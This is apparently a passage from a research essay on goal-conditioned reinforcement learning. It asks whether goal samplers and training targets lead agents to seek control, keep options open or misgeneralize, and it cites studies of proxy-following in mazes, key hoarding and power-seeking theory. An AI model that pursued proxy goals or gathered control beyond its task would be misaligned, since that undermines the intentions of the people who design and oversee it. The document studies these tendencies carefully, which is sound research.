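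Seeking empowerment and reaching goals can favor different environments, as an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues shows. A person has four possible goals and a board of seven switches that are irrelevant to all of them. In one version of the environment, the switches work but the goals can't be reached. Over three steps, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible sequences and 9 bits of empowerment. In the other version, the goals can be reached but the switches are frozen, with only 3.7 bits of empowerment. An agent that sought empowerment would prefer the first version, while one trained to reach the four goals would prefer the second.

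A drive for control also differs from a drive for coverage. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent rewarded for empowerment might stay in a small area where it can switch between many states. It would have a lot of control but might explore very little.

### A door that locks

Consider two rooms with four possible goal positions each. The agent starts in the first room, and the door locks permanently behind it when it enters the second, unless it spends one step wedging the door open. From the second room, the agent can reach all eight positions if the door is open (3 bits of empowerment), but only four if it is locked (2 bits).

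Suppose the goal is in the second room, three steps away, and each step gives a reward of −1. The episode ends with a reset that returns the agent to the first room and unlocks the door. The return is −3 if the agent lets the door lock and −4 if it wedges the door open, so the best policy lets it lock. The best policy does this for every goal in the second room, however varied the practice goals are. Sampling goals may require the agent to visit both rooms during training, but the reset already makes that possible.

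The answer can change if the goal switches during the episode. Suppose the agent has ten steps for its first goal and ten more for a second. If the new goal is in the second room, reaching it takes two steps. If it is in the first room, the agent needs three steps when the door is open but uses all ten when it is locked.

| Training condition | Total cost, door wedged | Total cost, door locked |
|---|---|---|
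| Reset after the first goal | 4 | 3 |
| New goal always in the second room | 6 | 5 |
| New goal in either room with equal probability | 6.5 | 9 |
| New goal always in the first room | 7 | 13 |

Wedging the door takes one step and saves seven if the new goal is in the first room, so it is worthwhile when the chance of that is above one in seven.

However, removing the reset is not enough by itself. The many-goals update described earlier has the same goal g on both sides, so each value estimates how well the agent will do at g alone. An agent trained this way may get stuck in the second room and fail at every later goal in the first, but its values will not connect those failures to the door. To learn the connection, the update needs a target such as

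r(s, a, g) + γ [ (1 − p) · max over b of Q(s′, b, g) + p · average over g′ of max over b of Q(s′, b, g′) ]

where p is the probability that the goal changes at this step and g′ is the new goal. The last term is the average value of the next state over all the goals that might come next. It rewards the agent for being in a position that suits many goals. A closely related measure in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' work, individual power, is based on the sum of the agent's chances of attaining each possible goal.

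Training with this target would favor a policy that keeps other goals reachable. If the policy can't detect whether its goal will change, it may keep wedging doors after deployment, even when each episode has only one goal. Training can favor similar behavior even with resets if the policy has to discover its goal from rewards, like the one ULEE trains, because it must act before it has identified which room it needs to reach.

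### Where a drive can remain

Some systems keep a component that favours variety or control. Aubret and colleagues describe hierarchical agents in which a manager chooses goals and a worker carries them out. If the manager chooses goals for their novelty and stays active after training, the whole system still seeks coverage, although the worker does not.

*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) trains one policy to set the size of the goal space and another to reach goals in and around it. The first policy's reward rises as the space grows, so the preference for a larger range of goals belongs to that policy. In an initial design, this reward depended on the logarithm of each dimension's width, so each further increase in width added less reward. In the final design, the policy outputs the logarithm of the width directly, which keeps the incentive constant.

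Garg and colleagues gave a goal-reaching agent an empowerment bonus, which is a more direct case because it changed the policy's own reward. Single-goal training is harder to classify because its exploration comes from representations inside the networks. But that exploration depends on updates to the representations, and the updates stop when training ends.

### What the policy does inherit

The sampler still has clear effects on the policy. Most directly, where the sampler sent the agent and how often affects which goals the policy can reach reliably, so two policies trained with the same reward can differ greatly in what they can do.

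A policy also inherits skill at manipulating particular variables, depending on the goal space and the reward. Choi and colleagues tested this with a point mass in a wind that randomly disturbs some dimensions of its movement. They let the width of the guess q(g | s) adapt separately in each dimension. In a two-dimensional test, the width settled at 0.37 in the calm dimension and 1.65 in the windy one. The resulting reward penalized an error in the calm dimension about 4.5 times as much as an equal error in the windy one. In a ten-dimensional version, the agent learned to reach goals in a calm dimension faster than a standard agent did. It had learned to put its effort into the dimensions where its commands had an effect, but its reward still depended only on its distance from the current goal.

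Training also affects what the policy does when it receives an unfamiliar goal. Pitis and colleagues observed that MEGA and OMEGA agents achieved more diverse goals in the ant maze than the agent trained on goals of intermediate difficulty. They suggest this would make the policies more robust to a change in the desired goals, but did not test it.

All of these are competences, meaning things the policy can do when a goal calls for them. A policy with a preference for control would seek control even when it didn't help with the goal. For example, a competent agent can wedge a door open when it needs to return, but an agent with a preference for control would use a step to do this even when it had no reason to return.

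Philosophers draw a similar distinction when they debate whether AI systems will seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that power would help achieve many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it, and argues that the first does not establish the second. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of the first claim, but acknowledges that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options. Its author expects such results to be more predictive when agents have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

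Formal results leave the same gap. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking, including optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions and reinforcement learning in small gridworlds. It also repeats a caution from Turner, lead author of the main theorems, that trained policies do not optimise reward. Even optimal policies preserve options only in some tasks. In the locked-door example with a reset, the optimal policy gives up control.

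### The case for shared habits

The formula for J(π) separates goals cleanly only if the policy can treat each goal separately, which a network with shared parameters cannot fully do. If an action helps with most practice goals, nearly every update reinforces it, and it may become a default that the goal input only weakly controls. Picking up a tool, keeping the gripper free and staying near a junction could all become such habits. An agent with many of them might appear to value control for its own sake.

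Training may do little to remove such a habit. Suppose an agent practises 100 goals equally often, 95 of them require a key, and fetching the key when it isn't needed wastes two steps. A policy that always fetches the key wastes an average of only 0.1 steps per episode, so the pressure to learn the exceptions is weak.

The sampler can strengthen or weaken this pressure by changing the mix of goals. If 30 of the 100 goals did not require the key, the average loss would be 0.6 steps. If most unexplored places lie behind locked doors, a sampler that favours the frontier will mostly propose goals that need the key. This may strengthen the habit without giving the policy any drive to explore.

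Usefulness for the given goal can explain most of this behaviour. An agent that fetches a key to reach a locked room is pursuing its goal. Habit helps explain the behaviour only when the agent fetches a key it doesn't need.

A habit of collecting keys on sight differs from a general preference for control. If a designer changed the locks so that the keys no longer opened anything, an agent that valued access would eventually stop collecting them and look for another way in, while an agent with the habit would keep collecting them.

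### Experiments on misgeneralization

An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it behaves competently in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers intended. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how this depends on the training environments. Their agents controlled a mouse in randomly generated mazes. The true goal nearly always coincided with a simpler proxy during training, but the two were separated in the test mazes.

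| Task | True goal | Proxy | Share of separating mazes that standard training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, using up one key for each | Collect keys | About 10% |

With smaller shares, standard training produced agents that followed the proxy. The paper proves a corresponding result for returns scaled between 0 and 1. If separating mazes make up a share α of training, and training stops within ε of the best possible average return, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can meet this stopping criterion whenever α ≤ ε. The key habit in the previous example persists for much the same reason.

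The keys-and-chests environment comes closest to a test of resource-seeking. The training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so keys were scarce and it made sense to collect every one. The test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, and agents that had misgeneralized spent too much effort on keys they couldn't use. This is evidence that agents can keep a habit after it stops being useful, but it doesn't show that they valued having options in general.

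Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared standard training with methods that select mazes by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. An agent that follows a proxy goal has high regret in mazes where doing so doesn't achieve the true goal, so these methods select those mazes more often. The researchers prove that a policy that nearly minimises its worst-case regret cannot misgeneralize badly within the set of mazes considered.

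In practice, the results depended on how well the program could estimate regret. The strongest method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to mazes it has already selected. When it calculated the best possible return exactly, it was robust on all three tasks at every non-zero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. When it used the best return seen so far, it did worse than standard training on the keys and chests task. These estimates were biased because high returns are rare in the test-type mazes, which contain few chests.

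A goal sampler could use regret in the same way. Unlike GoalGAN, it would stop proposing goals beyond the slippery ramp once the agent climbed the ramp as often as the best policy can, because exact regret would then be zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this, because they varied the mazes and kept the reward rule fixed.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the goals themselves. They trained 298 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents kept one goal throughout training, while others switched to a second after 3 million steps. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair.

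The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, although they had never had to choose between these pairs during training. A model that assigned each object one score per agent correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour. Agents continued to favour features of their first goal after training on the second, and agents trained on a wider variety of features pursued more kinds of object.

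These results suggest that practice goals can leave lasting preferences, at least for visible features. The order of the goals mattered less than which goals the agent had practised. A model that ignored the order predicted choices almost as well as one that included it, while a model that used only the last goal did clearly worse. If this applied to goal samplers, the overall mix of practice goals would matter more than the order in which the sampler chose them.

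However, that inference is uncertain. Brown and Young's agents received no goal as input, so they had to store their goal in the policy itself. A goal-conditioned policy can read its goal from the input, so it has less need to learn a fixed preference. Brown and Young also trained only one agent per sequence of goals and did not measure whether agents kept options open or gathered resources they did not need.

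### An experiment that would vary the sampler

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that changes the goal sampler and then measures whether the trained policy misgeneralizes, keeps its options open or seeks resources. Such an experiment could use the locked-door environment.

Agents would train with the same network, learning algorithm, goal space and relabeling rule but different samplers, such as uniform sampling, GoalGAN, Skew-Fit and MEGA. Some practice goals would lie in the second room. Others would require a round trip, such as fetching a block, so that wedging the door was sometimes useful. Half the agents would train with a reset after every goal. The other half would receive new goals during the episode and learn from a target that included the value of those later goals.

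The test would use single goals in the second room, with a reset after each, so leaving the door open would not help the agent. The researchers would vary the number of extra steps needed to wedge the door open and record the most that each agent took. An agent that responded only to its current goal would not take even one extra step. In the earlier example, an agent that expected a new goal in either room with equal probability would save 3.5 steps on average if the door were open, so it should take up to three extra steps to wedge it.

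The samplers would also produce agents with different skills, which could distort the comparison, so the test should include only goals that every agent reaches reliably, and each condition needs several training runs. The researchers should also match the share of round-trip goals across samplers, because a sampler that proposed more of them would strengthen the wedging habit for that reason alone. A second test could replace the wedge with an unfamiliar way to keep the door open, such as a switch the agent has learned to use for other purposes. An agent should use the switch if it has a general preference for control, but not if it has only a wedging habit.
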